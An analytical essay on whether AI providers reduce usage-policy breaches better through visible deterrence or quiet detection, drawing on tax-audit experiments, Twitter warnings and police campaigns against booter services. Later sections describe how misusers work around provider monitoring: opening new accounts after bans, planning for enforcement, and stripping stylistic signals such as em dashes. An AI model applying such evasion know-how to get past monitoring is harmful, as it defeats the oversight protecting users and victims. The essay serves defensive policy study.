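# Deterrence versus detection in enforcing AI usage policies

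## How AI providers enforce usage policies, and how deterrence is modelled

Companies that provide access to AI models publish usage policies, which set out what people may not do with the models. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) each have one, though some companies call it an acceptable use policy or a prohibited use policy. A misuser is anyone who uses a model in a way the policy forbids, or tries to. Providers look for misusers with automated systems and human reviewers, and respond with measures ranging from a warning to a permanent ban.

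Enforcement can reduce misuse through detection, where the provider finds a breach that has happened or is under way, or through deterrence, where a person who expects to be caught and punished may never commit the breach. These aims can conflict, since a provider that wants to deter has to let people know it is watching, while a provider that wants to catch as many misusers as possible may prefer to keep its methods secret. Which approach does more good is an empirical question. The best evidence comes from taxation, where governments have run random audits and sent randomly assigned letters, and it applies to AI only to the extent that AI users make decisions as taxpayers do.

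### From the rule to the police

For *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) read the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them and OpenAI's 46. Developers make the rules legally binding by writing them into their terms of service or a model's licence. They alone decide what counts as acceptable, and Klyman found that they rarely disclosed how they enforced the rules.

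Some restrictions, such as the ban on sexual material involving children, apply to everyone in all circumstances. Many others depend on who is asking and why. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets a person look for weaknesses in a computer system only with the owner's authorisation. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* allows exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds. Providers therefore often cannot tell from the wording of a request whether it breaches their policy.

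OpenAI once relied more on checking people in advance. Until November 2022, it required developers to register their applications. It then dropped the requirement and turned to monitoring, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). Some advance checks remain. Under the version in force since 20 November 2026, law-enforcement and national-security customers need approval first, as do companies that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. Everyone else can start immediately but can lose access for breaking the rules.

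Enforcement against a particular user usually starts with an automated flag. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the company's tools, including classifiers (programs that sort content into categories, such as harmless or threatening), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Anthropic uses versions of Claude as classifiers, and its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that several can run at once, each looking for one kind of harm. Another system summarizes individual exchanges and searches the summaries for misuse that is visible only across many of them, such as an automated influence campaign. Coverage varies across the industry and even within one company. For example, how closely Google monitors its cloud customers depends on the model and the contract.

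When a flag is raised, Anthropic can immediately add instructions that steer Claude's reply away from harm or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. Either step affects only that one reply, and Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

Human reviewers then check at least some flags. OpenAI's reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and the account's behaviour over time, then decide whether the user broke the rules, the case needs a closer look, or they can dismiss it. OpenAI describes this review as the normal consequence of a flag, but its *Transparency & content moderation*, updated a week later, says only that staff "may" review what the automated systems find. Google's *Abuse monitoring* says employees may confirm or correct the automated verdict.

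Most penalties for violations are mild. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the usual response to problematic content on ChatGPT is a warning or a block, and the company bans accounts only in "a very limited set of circumstances". OpenAI also suspends accounts temporarily, and it may close an account permanently if violations continue after a warning. Anthropic may warn users, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access, if it suspects a violation. An earlier version of its policy set a higher bar, requiring Anthropic to have learned of a violation before it acted. According to Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company may also temporarily apply more sensitive filters to repeat violators.

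When enforcing its policies on developers who use Gemini through its programming interface (API), Google first emails them to understand what they are doing. It may then limit their usage and temporarily suspend their access. As a last resort, it may permanently close their access to the API, and may also close their access to other Google services. On the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google warns users of its consumer products that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on their whole Google account.

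All three companies accept appeals. OpenAI and Google put an appeal link in the notice they send, while Anthropic requires banned users to log in to reach a form. The companies list possible sanctions, nearly always with the word "may", but seldom tie a given breach to a given consequence, so someone considering misuse has to guess both the punishment and the chance of receiving it.

Providers report a few kinds of cases to outside organisations. Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material to the authorities, and OpenAI reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house. OpenAI also notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

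One Canadian case went through nearly every stage. In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account, human reviewers examined it, and the company banned it. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told a Canadian minister that the reviewers considered referring the case to the police but decided against it because they saw no credible and imminent planning. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that Canadian police allege the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge the following February. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered a second account belonging to the attacker only after the attacker's name became public. By then OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, and O'Leary wrote that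 it would have referred the first account to the police under the new criteria.

### What a ban is supposed to do

If the ban in June 2025 had kept its target off ChatGPT for good, it would have worked by incapacitation, which means stopping someone by removing their access. Incapacitation does not depend on what the person fears or expects. A prison sentence stops a burglar in the same way for as long as it lasts. But incapacitation works only while the person cannot regain access, and the second account shows that a ban can fail to prevent that.

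Deterrence works through expectations, and *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) separates two forms of it. Specific deterrence is the change in later behaviour among people who have been audited. General deterrence is the effect on the wider population, which only knows or believes that audits take place. A ChatGPT user who stops breaking the usage policy after a warning is an example of specific deterrence, and one who reads about bans in the news and never tries breaking it is an example of general deterrence.

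How much a provider catches depends on its detection rate, the share of all breaches that it finds. This differs from its audit rate, the share of accounts that it reviews, because a provider could run every conversation past a poor classifier and still miss most breaches. How much a provider deters depends on the perceived detection rate, which is what would-be misusers believe the detection rate to be. A provider can greatly improve its classifiers without deterring any more people if nobody outside hears about it. It could also deter people for a while if they believe its classifiers are better than they are.

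### When a breach pays

The standard model of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, which first appeared in 1968, set aside theories about the criminal character and treated an offence as an ordinary choice. People offend if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. In its simplest form, a person breaks the rule if

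b > p × s

where b is the benefit of the breach, p is the chance of getting caught as the person perceives it, and s is the cost of the sanction to that person.

This formula also applies to bans. Suppose that a replacement account costs $20, that the provider catches 2% of forbidden requests, and that misusers know both figures. Each forbidden request then has an expected cost of 0.02 × $20, or 40 cents. Anyone who values a forbidden answer at more than that will go ahead.

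The threshold changes slightly if the provider blocks the requests it catches. The misuser then gets the benefit only 98% of the time, so the threshold rises to about 41 cents. The difference is trivial at low detection rates but large at high ones. A provider that catches all misuse only after answering still fails to deter anybody whose benefit exceeds $20, while one that blocks all misuse leaves no benefit to pursue.

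In the formula, a 2% risk of losing $20 counts the same as a certain loss of 40 cents. Becker's version uses expected utility, which allows for attitudes to risk. People who dislike risk will avoid some breaches that would benefit them on average, and people who enjoy it will commit some that would not. According to an old piece of judicial wisdom, the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In the model, raising p by a tenth has more effect than raising s by a tenth only if offenders like risk. Becker cites early estimates from US state data on seven felonies, in which the chance of conviction usually did have the larger effect.

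Becker mainly wanted to know what the authorities should do. He added up the damage from offences and the costs of catching, convicting and punishing offenders, then looked for the p and s that minimise the total. Catching people is expensive, but a fine costs society almost nothing because it only transfers money from one party to another. So if offenders care only about the product p × s, a government can save money without any rise in crime by catching very few offenders and fining them heavily.

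An AI provider cannot follow this advice very far. It can refer a few serious cases to the police, and Google can threaten the loss of a user's whole Google account, but the heaviest sanction is usually a ban, which costs a misuser who can replace the account no more than the price of a new one. Providers therefore mostly cannot make up for a low detection rate with harsher penalties. In the example above, doubling the detection rate to 4% raises the expected cost of a request to only 80 cents.

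For other users, though, a ban is extremely costly. When Anthropic cut off the company Belo over an alleged breach, 60 employees lost the tool they worked with, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude*. If losing access cost a firm $50,000 (an invented figure) and 2% of forbidden requests were detected, each such request would have an expected cost of $1,000. At the same detection rate, the same ban is therefore a serious threat to a business with lawful work to lose but a minor expense to someone who opened an account to misuse it.

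Mistakes weaken deterrence further. Anthropic acknowledges that its safety features produce false negatives as well as false positives, where permitted use is flagged as a violation. If permitted requests also carry some chance q of a ban, following the rules lowers a user's expected penalty by only (p − q) × s. With p at 2% and q at 0.5%, the deterrent falls from 40 cents to 30 cents.

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the same reasoning to income tax in 1972. The economist Rablen regards their model as little more than a specific application of Becker's. Sandmo, in *An Evasive Topic*, restates it for a taxpayer who earns W, faces a tax rate t and hides an amount e from the tax office. If the office never notices, the taxpayer ends up with

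(1 − t)W + te.

If it does notice, the taxpayer owes a penalty rate θ, which is higher than t, on the hidden amount, and ends up with

(1 − t)W − (θ − t)e.

When the chance of detection is p, the average gain from hiding income is (1 − p)te − p(θ − t)e, which simplifies to (t − pθ)e. Hiding at least a little income therefore pays whenever t > pθ. This is Becker's condition applied to each dollar hidden, with t as the benefit and θ as the sanction.

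Taken literally, the condition implies that nearly everybody should evade tax. If the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, evasion pays for anyone whose chance of detection is below one half, and audit rates are well under 10%. Critics have held this against the model. Sandmo replies that taxpayers act on the chance of detection they perceive, which some data indicate is well above the true one. He adds that for wages the true chance is close to 1, however few returns the tax office audits, because employers report wages to it directly. People may also have a conscience, or fear disgrace. If c stands for the discomfort of breaking a rule, the condition becomes b > p × s + c, and some people will comply even when b exceeds p × s.

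The basic model also does not explain how a ban could reform the person banned. It assumes that the taxpayer already knows p and θ, so they learn nothing from an audit and, as Beer and colleagues point out, have no reason to behave differently the year after. The model easily accommodates general deterrence, but specific deterrence requires a further assumption, such as that people learn from an audit that the risk is greater or smaller than they had thought.

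### A quiet regime and a visible one

Two hypothetical providers, each facing 1,000 intended breaches, illustrate the trade-off between catching and deterring misuse. The quiet provider publishes nothing about its enforcement, deters nobody and catches 20% of breaches. The visible provider publicises its enforcement, which deters some people but also teaches some misusers what to avoid, so it catches only 10% of attempted breaches.

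| | Quiet | Visible |
|---|---|---|
| Intended breaches | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deterred | 0 | 300 |
| Attempted | 1,000 | 700 |
| Caught | 200 | 70 |
| Stopped in total | 200 | 370 |
| Succeed | 800 | 630 |

If the visible provider deters D breaches, it stops D + 0.1 × (1,000 − D) in total, or 100 + 0.9D. That exceeds the quiet provider's 200 once D is greater than about 111, or just over one intended breach in nine, even though visibility halves the detection rate in this example. If the visible provider deters only 30 breaches, it stops 127 in total, fewer than the quiet provider.

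The visible provider catches 70 misusers and the other catches 200, so the visible provider looks worse on the measure that is easiest to publish. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), for example, reports that Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. Such a total counts only catches, and anyone who used ban totals to judge the two regimes would rank the worse one higher.

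The calculation treats every catch as preventing the harm, which does not always hold. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI caught the breach and closed the account, but the attack still took place. If half of all catches come too late or change nothing, the quiet provider prevents 100 harms and the visible one 335, and the break-even point falls from 111 deterred breaches to about 53. Ineffective catches strengthen the case for deterrence, because a breach that is never attempted does no damage, however good or bad the provider's response would have been.

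Two other complications favour the quiet provider. The example counts each catch as one breach stopped, but a ban that really kept a persistent misuser out would prevent all the later breaches as well, and a regime with more catches would gain more from this. Then there is displacement, misuse that moves to another account, provider or model instead of stopping. If more than 170 of the 300 deterred breaches simply happened elsewhere, the visible provider would prevent fewer than 200. (The misusers whom the quiet provider catches can also go elsewhere, so its own 200 is not safe either.)

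### Where taxpayers and AI users differ

Tax research can quantify some of these factors, especially how people react to audits and warning letters. Whether the results apply to AI users depends on several differences between AI users and taxpayers.

A tax office knows who its taxpayers are and keeps their records from year to year, whereas an AI provider often knows more about an account than about the person behind it. OpenAI requires identity or age verification for only some accounts. Incapacitation and specific deterrence are both weaker when a banned user can return unrecognized, and it is not yet known how many do.

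Tax penalties are fines that grow with the offence. In the Allingham–Sandmo model, a taxpayer who hides twice as much pays twice the penalty, so large evasion is no safer per dollar than small evasion. An account ban is the same whatever the user did. It therefore deters least when the user gains most from the breach, and a user who already expects a ban has little reason to avoid further breaches. Referral to the police is the exception, because the sanction can match the gravity of the case.

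Most people file a tax return once a year and learn only slowly how likely they are to be caught cheating. An AI user may make hundreds of requests in a day and sees at once whether the model answers. According to Sandmo, mistaken beliefs about detection help to keep taxpayers honest, but such beliefs may not last long among AI users. Making more requests also raises a misuser's chance of being caught. At a detection rate of 2% per request, the chance of being caught at least once is about 64% after 50 requests and 87% after 100. Reporting the risk per request can therefore give a very different impression of a system from reporting the risk per account.

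Tax audits are slow and expensive. Beer and colleagues put the average cost in the US at $564 by post and $6,418 face to face, so most taxpayers are never audited. Classifiers read text in bulk at a tiny fraction of that price. AI providers therefore have less trouble checking enough cases than recognising a breach. A tax authority can compare a return with what an employer or a bank has reported, but no third party tells an AI provider why a user wants an answer.

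The provider also decides whether a user has broken its rules. Sandmo warns that the tax model equates discovery with conviction, although tax authorities sometimes lose in court. This simplification fits AI providers better, since they can suspend a user on suspicion and decide the appeal themselves. Punishment is therefore faster but probably less accurate, and wrongful bans weaken deterrence.

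Finally, taxpayers can avoid the tax office only by leaving the country or working off the books, whereas AI users can switch to another provider. They can also run a model whose developer has released it for anyone to download, as 12 of the 30 developers in Klyman's survey had done with their leading models. A warning letter that raises reported income brings in revenue for the treasury, but when a warning reduces forbidden requests at one AI company, some of the drop may be misuse that has moved out of that company's sight.

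## The case for visible enforcement

The case for visible enforcement is that most of a ban's benefit comes from deterring people who hear about it. Telling them takes a provider almost no extra effort, and a provider that enforces its policy silently loses that benefit.

A provider can also make its enforcement visible without helping misusers much, by telling users that it looks for breaches and closes accounts but not explaining how its classifiers work. In the earlier comparison of two hypothetical providers, visibility halved the share of attempts caught. If visibility instead left detection at 20% and deterred only a tenth of the 1,000 intended breaches, the visible provider would stop 280 of them (100 deterred and 180 caught), while the quiet one would stop 200.

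### Taxpayers whom nobody audits

Researchers have tried for about 40 years to measure how tax audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) affect people who are not audited. The most recent attempt is a working paper by Plumley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), *The Comprehensive General Indirect Effect of Auditing Individual Income Tax Returns*. It draws on an IRS programme that thoroughly examines randomly selected tax returns, which shows how much income the population as a whole misreports.

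As the agency's budget shrank, its overall audit rate fell from 1% in 2008 to 0.5% in 2014. The rate dropped by almost 80% for people with incomes between $200,000 and $1 million and no self-employment, but rose by 12% for people with lower incomes and a small amount of self-employment revenue. Plumley and colleagues compared each taxpayer's misreporting with the audit rate for similar taxpayers in an earlier year. They used an earlier year because news of audits spreads slowly, and because misreporting cannot have caused audits that came before it.

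By one estimate, each dollar spent on tax audits brings in about $3 directly and another $5 to $20 through better compliance in the general population. Four older studies put the indirect revenue at 2 to 11 times the direct revenue, with the highest figure from Plumley's 1996 work. Two others found mixed evidence.

The IRS did not vary audit rates at random in any of this research. The economy and other conditions also changed while audits declined, and Plumley and colleagues acknowledge that models of this kind depend heavily on controlling for everything else that affects compliance. The range from $5 to $20 is also very wide. Audits probably bring in more from people who are not audited than from those who are, but the evidence does not establish how much more.

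Random audits give a firmer figure, but only for specific deterrence, the effect on the people audited. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) compared people the IRS had randomly selected for audits of their 2006–2014 returns with similar people it had not selected. The average audit initially raised $1,026. Over the next 14 years, the audited people paid additional tax worth $3,258 after discounting, or 3.2 times as much. An AI provider could get the same kind of benefit from its bans without publicising them. The researchers did not measure general deterrence, so they regard their ratio as a possible lower bound on the total.

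### How the news travels

Audits can deter other people only if those people find out about them, and taxpayers do not know the current audit rate. In *Heard it through the Grapevine*, Boning, Guyton and colleagues used an experiment to trace how news of enforcement reaches taxpayers. An IRS algorithm had flagged 12,172 firms as at some risk of falling behind on payroll taxes and the income tax they withhold from wages. In early 2015 the agency sent an officer to visit 4,209 of these firms, chosen at random, wrote to another 4,069, and left the remaining 3,894 alone as a control group. Firms still at risk three months later received a second visit or letter.

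In the quarter after the visit, the visited firms paid an average of $3,686 more than the control group. A year after the visit, the difference was still $1,652. Each firm in the experiment shared a tax preparer with 23 other firms on average. By the fourth quarter, each firm that shared a preparer with a visited firm was paying an extra $243. Over the year, these firms' extra payments came to 1.2 times those of the visited firms. Preparers may have passed on the news when they next spoke to their clients, which would explain the delay.

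Letters did far less. They raised the share of firms that paid any tax by three percentage points for one quarter and had no measurable effect on other firms.

The 1.2 ratio is not very reliable. An earlier version of *Heard it Through the Grapevine* (Boning, Guyton and colleagues, 2018) analysed the same experiment and put the effect through tax preparers at 0.13 times the direct effect. It also found that subsidiaries of visited firms paid less tax, which cancelled most of the gain. The earlier version estimated percentage changes and based its ratio on the first quarter, whereas the later one estimated dollar amounts, capped the largest payments and added up four quarters. Even in the later version, only the fourth-quarter effect on neighbours is clearly different from zero. The experiment is good evidence that news of enforcement can spread, but it does little to establish how large the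 resulting effect is.

Who spreads the news also matters. The 2018 version found no effect on firms that shared only a postcode with a visited firm. A tax preparer has a professional reason to know about enforcement and tell clients about it, while the business next door may never hear of the visit.

Letters can have wider effects when they contain specific evidence. In Uganda, sellers and buyers both report their transactions for value-added tax, so the tax authority can see when their reports disagree. In *Firm Networks and Tax Compliance* (2025), Almunia, Henning and colleagues tested letters that pointed out these discrepancies to the seller, the buyer or both. Firms corrected 23.8% of the discrepancies in the letters, 14 times the rate in the control group. Sellers made most of the corrections even when only the buyer had received a letter, so the firms must have talked to each other.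 According to an earlier abstract of the paper (2024), firms also corrected transactions not listed in the letters, including some with other trading partners. The American letters contained only a general warning about falling payments, which may be why they had no such effect, although the two countries differ in many other ways.

Some business customers of AI providers have people who could play the preparer's part, such as lawyers, compliance staff or consultants who work for several firms. A company that loses access to Claude may also tell its trading partners why its service has stopped. But private users usually talk to a model alone, and nobody else sees the warning or the ban. A provider cannot rely on word of mouth to inform these users about its enforcement, so it has to tell them itself.

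Tax authorities can also increase compliance by drawing attention to the punishment for evasion. For *The 100 Million Nudge*, Holz, List and colleagues worked with the Dominican Republic's tax authority on messages to more than 28,000 self-employed people and 56,000 firms. Messages that stressed prison sentences or the public naming of tax evaders greatly increased compliance. An AI provider can publicize its penalties too, but it can rarely do more than close an account.

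### Warnings of suspension on Twitter

The loss of an account was also the penalty in an experiment on Twitter (now X). For *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues collected 600,000 tweets in July 2020 that contained words from a dictionary of hateful terms. They expected Twitter to suspend some of the people who had posted them, so they saved lists of those people's followers in advance. After the suspensions, they looked for followers who used hateful terms in at least 3% of their own tweets. They ended up with 4,327 such people, who between them followed 27 suspended users.

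The researchers randomly assigned these followers to a control group or to one of six warnings. They posted the warnings publicly from their own accounts, which had about 100 followers each. In them, they told recipients that Twitter had suspended someone they followed, and that they could lose their own accounts for hateful language. The experiment tested general deterrence because the recipients had kept their accounts and were learning about someone else's punishment.

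Over the following week, the share of tweets that were hateful fell by 0.7 percentage points from an average of 7%, a drop of 10%. The average participant posted about eight tweets a day, so each warning prevented roughly 0.4 hateful tweets that week. The most politely worded warning, which acknowledged the recipient's right to self-expression, led to a drop of 15 to 20%, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings may reduce hate speech on Twitter, new study finds* (2021). The effect had disappeared a month later.

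Fear of suspension may not explain even the short-lived effect. Messages that emphasised what users would lose with their accounts did worst, and the researchers could not distinguish the effect of either version from zero. People with more followers, who presumably had more to lose, did not respond more strongly, and anonymous users, who might have felt safer, did not respond less. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may simply have made people think about their language. If so, an AI provider could get the same benefit by politely reminding users of its rules, whatever they believed about its detection rate. But the differences between groups were hard to measure with a sample of this size, so the experiment does not rule out deterrence.

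An official warning might work better than one from a stranger with 100 followers. It might also provoke a backlash, although the researchers saw no sign of one in response to their own messages. They doubted that the method would work as well on a site such as Reddit, where users do not follow one another and would be learning of a stranger's suspension, and AI users are even more isolated from one another than Reddit users are.

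A provider that wanted a lasting effect would probably have to repeat its warnings, but the experiment tested only one warning per person. Repeating them would take little effort, though, because the provider can display them automatically when a user makes a suspicious request. Twitter tried something similar in 2020, when it asked people to reconsider potentially offensive replies before posting them. It reported that 34% of those who saw the prompt either reviewed their reply or did not send it.

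### Warning off the customers of cyberattack services

Police have used warnings against denial-of-service attacks, a crime that resembles casual AI misuse in several ways. The attacker floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters carry out these attacks for anyone who pays, typically $10 to $20 a month. Their customers are often young people with little technical skill, and they can quickly switch to another booter if one closes.

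From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google search adverts that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. The adverts warned young people that the attacks were illegal. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured the results with a network of decoy servers that attackers unwittingly used. It indexed attacks on each country to 100 in June 2016 and compared the trends. During 2017 the slope was 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the US. During the campaign the US slope rose to 6.8, while the UK slope fell to −0.1, so attacks on the UK had stopped growing. They stayed flat until August 2018, then jumped and began to rise again.

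Richard Clayton, one of the researchers, told KrebsOnSecurity (2020) that the advertising campaign cost less than £10,000. The campaign involved no booter closures or arrests, so any effect must have come from changing people's decisions. Attacks levelled off but did not fall, which fits the researchers' view that the adverts deterred newcomers more than established customers.

But the NCA had not chosen the UK at random, and other things happened there at around the same time. Days before the adverts began, a British court sentenced a teenager over a booter called vDOS. Attacks on the UK then fell by 20% for three weeks, which is too brief to explain a flat trend of more than six months. In April 2018 an international police operation closed another booter, Webstresser, and police planned to visit or warn 250 of its British users, but the operation had no statistically significant effect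 on attacks on the UK. Even so, half a year of data from one country is not enough to separate the effect of the adverts from other influences.

Later campaigns did not clearly reproduce the result. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven campaigns that police ran in 2021 and 2022 in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden. Using a dataset of about two million attacks, the researchers compared attacks on these countries with attacks on six similar countries without campaigns. The effects were mixed, and they concluded that the campaigns were "not clearly effective" in the short term. This does not prove that the campaigns failed, because the data recorded the locations of victims rather than attackers, and many attackers live abroad. In one set of booter records, 48% of the attacks on the Netherlands came from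 within the country.

Moneva and Leukfeldt also review experiments with warning banners. On decoy computers set up to attract hackers, banners did not reduce the number of break-ins but appeared to shorten them, though the researchers could not reliably tell people from automated programs. In another experiment, some banners halved the number of visits to a website advertising "barely legal" pornography. Warnings can apparently have a large effect on people still deciding whether to go ahead, but much less on those who have already begun.

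Arrests and takedowns remove booter services, so a fall in attacks may reflect incapacitation as well as deterrence. Collier and colleagues identified five periods between June 2016 and April 2019 when attacks worldwide dropped well below the expected level. Each followed an action against booters or attackers.

| Event | Average fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
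| Sentencing in the vDOS case (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of Webstresser (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, and other actions (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |

The researchers looked for drops first and then matched them to events, so the table leaves out actions that had no visible effect. Several well-publicised court sentences did not coincide with a drop, and the researchers found no consistent effect from court cases. The longest reductions followed measures that made booters harder to find or use, which is evidence against relying on publicity alone.

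Publicity may still have contributed. After the FBI operation, new booters opened within about a month, yet attacks did not start growing again until March. The researchers suggest that news of the operation or the FBI notices on the seized websites put customers off, or that customers could not find a booter that worked. Visible enforcement can also provoke retaliation. After the Dutch police led the action against Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks.

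Newer takedowns have had weaker effects. Several of the same researchers presented a follow-up study, *Assessing the Aftermath*, in 2025, according to FastNetMon's *Cambridge study examines global law enforcement efforts against DDoS-for-hire services* (2025). *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the research group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that attacks recovered about six weeks after a first wave of closures and in some cases exceeded their earlier level. A second wave, in May 2023, had almost no measurable effect, and two major booters survived both waves. Customers may have noticed that they could still buy attacks and that little happened to people who did.

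Police have since addressed customers more directly. After closing a booter called DigitalStress, the UK's National Crime Agency issued a message to the service's users that included "We are watching you. Is it worth it?" Such a message deters only people who believe it, and AI users would soon notice if a provider announced strict monitoring but seldom acted.

### What threat reports are for

AI providers already publicise some of their enforcement through threat reports, which describe misuse they found and stopped. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic says it believes it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services. It also hopes to help other developers recognise similar activity, give governments and civil society a clearer view of new threats, and strengthen collective defences. It does not list deterring misusers as a reason for publishing.

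The choice of cases reflects the intended readers. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel activity it had found between December 2025 and August 2026, and notes that the cases "aren't typical misuse". They involve groups such as suspected state spies, extortion gangs and commercial spyware vendors. The cases are useful to a security team at another company, but they give somebody tempted to have Claude write fake product reviews little reason to think Anthropic might notice.

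Even readers who do recognise themselves in the report could reasonably conclude either that determined misusers eventually get caught or that they get banned only after they have done what they set out to do. The report shows that Anthropic can find skilled attackers, which should raise the perceived detection rate. But it also describes how much some of them achieved. Anthropic linked one Russian espionage operation to the targeting of more than 20 organisations, and another attacker took data belonging to about 200 customers of a single software company.

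Threat reports are a poor test of visible enforcement because they are written for defenders. If they deterred nobody, that would show only that such documents do not deter attackers. Messages meant to deter would have to reach ordinary users, preferably when they are about to break a rule, and describe breaches like the ones they are considering.

### Whether casual misuse is worth deterring

A sceptic could accept these results but object that they concern the wrong people. The Twitter users were posting insults in public, and the NCA was addressing young people who searched Google for illegal services, so neither group resembles an espionage agency. Anthropic reports that sophisticated and persistent groups continuously test its safeguards and try to get around them. These groups already know that the company is looking for them, so they would learn nothing new from another warning.

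Casual misusers, however, may account for most breaches. A small risk or a reminder is also most likely to deter them, because they gain little from a breach and haven't prepared to avoid detection. Deterring them would reduce the number of flags and leave reviewers more time for dangerous cases. It might also keep some people from moving on to more serious misuse. Police use the adverts partly because they see denial-of-service attacks as a possible route into more serious cybercrime. Casual AI misusers might progress in the same way, although none of these studies tested that.

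This reply is stronger if one counts breaches than if one counts harm. Suppose that casual misusers commit 900 of every 1,000 breaches and that warnings prevent 90 of those. Total breaches then fall by 9%. But if each of the other 100 breaches does 50 times as much damage as a casual one, total harm falls by only about 1.5%. Warnings could still be well worth the small effort they take, but they would leave the provider with nearly all of the harm.

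No published figure shows what share of breaches, and of the resulting harm, comes from people who have broken the rules only once or twice and have not tried to hide it. Anthropic's total of banned accounts does not show how many people were behind them, how often each broke the rules or how serious the breaches were. A provider could estimate both shares by thoroughly reviewing a random sample of all use and grouping the breaches by person as far as it can.

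To learn whether visibility deters these people, the provider could show a warning to a randomly chosen half of its users and follow both halves for several months. Automated flags would not measure the result reliably, because some warned users might phrase their requests less obviously, and flags would then fall even if breaches did not. Human reviewers would have to judge random samples from both halves without knowing who had seen the warning. The provider would also have to look for warned users who had moved to new accounts, and it would need help from its competitors to find those who had switched to other services.

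## The case for quiet detection

If a few people do most of the harm, a provider may do better to say little about its enforcement and concentrate on catching them. In the example above, the 100 serious breaches in every 1,000 caused about 85% of the damage. Catching two more serious breaches in time would prevent more harm than deterring 90 casual ones.

### Misusers who plan for bans

Publicity does little to discourage people who already expect to lose accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes scam centres that very often start again after a ban, with some changes to their behaviour. When WhatsApp banned one centre's fake investment groups, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them. Workers at another centre asked ChatGPT what criminal penalties online scammers face, so they had at least considered punishment far worse than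 a ban.

Some groups plan for enforcement. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a team, probably at a private Chinese company working for provincial governments, that used ChatGPT to edit its work reports. One of these reports analysed Facebook at length and discussed how to keep accounts running when the platform acted against them.

Most people do not bother to cheat against a strong anti-cheat system in online games, according to Koskinas in *Vanguard hits new ‘Bans-Per-Second’ record*, an update from the games company Riot. Those who persist will spend thousands of dollars on accounts and hardware. An AI provider's visible enforcement may likewise have already deterred everyone it can, in which case more publicity would achieve little. But a provider that went silent could lose that deterrence.

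### What an unsuspecting user gives away

People who do not think they are being watched may reveal much more than a single forbidden request. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help with a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations", and these reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. They also pointed to at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and many earlier operations. If OpenAI had closed the account after the refused request, it would have missed any later reports.

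A Cambodian network that ran a fake dating agency was just as careless. It used ChatGPT to write daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to them and the sum the scammers hoped to extract. In isolated cases, workers asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

However, OpenAI had been publishing threat reports for two years by the time it described these cases. The users either did not know that the company looked for misuse or did not care. They were careless despite the publicity, which weakens the argument for hiding the existence of monitoring. Other misusers may have read the reports and become more careful, which would make OpenAI less likely to find them.

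Victims can also lose more money while the provider watches. The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, although OpenAI could not verify this. If the true figure were $5,000 a day, two more weeks of observation could cost victims $70,000. The delay would be worthwhile only if the provider learned enough to prevent greater losses.

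### Rules and signals that people work around

Published rules can help people stay just inside them. One Nigerian scam operation pointed ChatGPT to a social media platform's public terms of service and asked it to check draft adverts for compliance. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, describe how US law schools responded to a magazine's published ranking formula. Some cut their full-time intake to raise median test scores, or created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

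AI providers can hide the signals they use to find breaches of their usage policies. OpenAI reports that a meaningful share of threat activity consists of requests that could be innocent, such as translating a text or creating a website. It therefore looks for patterns of behaviour, which people misusing its models could change if it published them. Providers can't keep the rules themselves secret, because users have to know what they are agreeing to. Klyman also notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their policies to regulators and to companies that build on the models.

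Misusers follow public discussion of such signals. For months, people online had treated em dashes as a possible sign of AI writing. OpenAI then found that a scam network, probably in Cambodia, was asking ChatGPT to leave them out or apparently removing them by hand.

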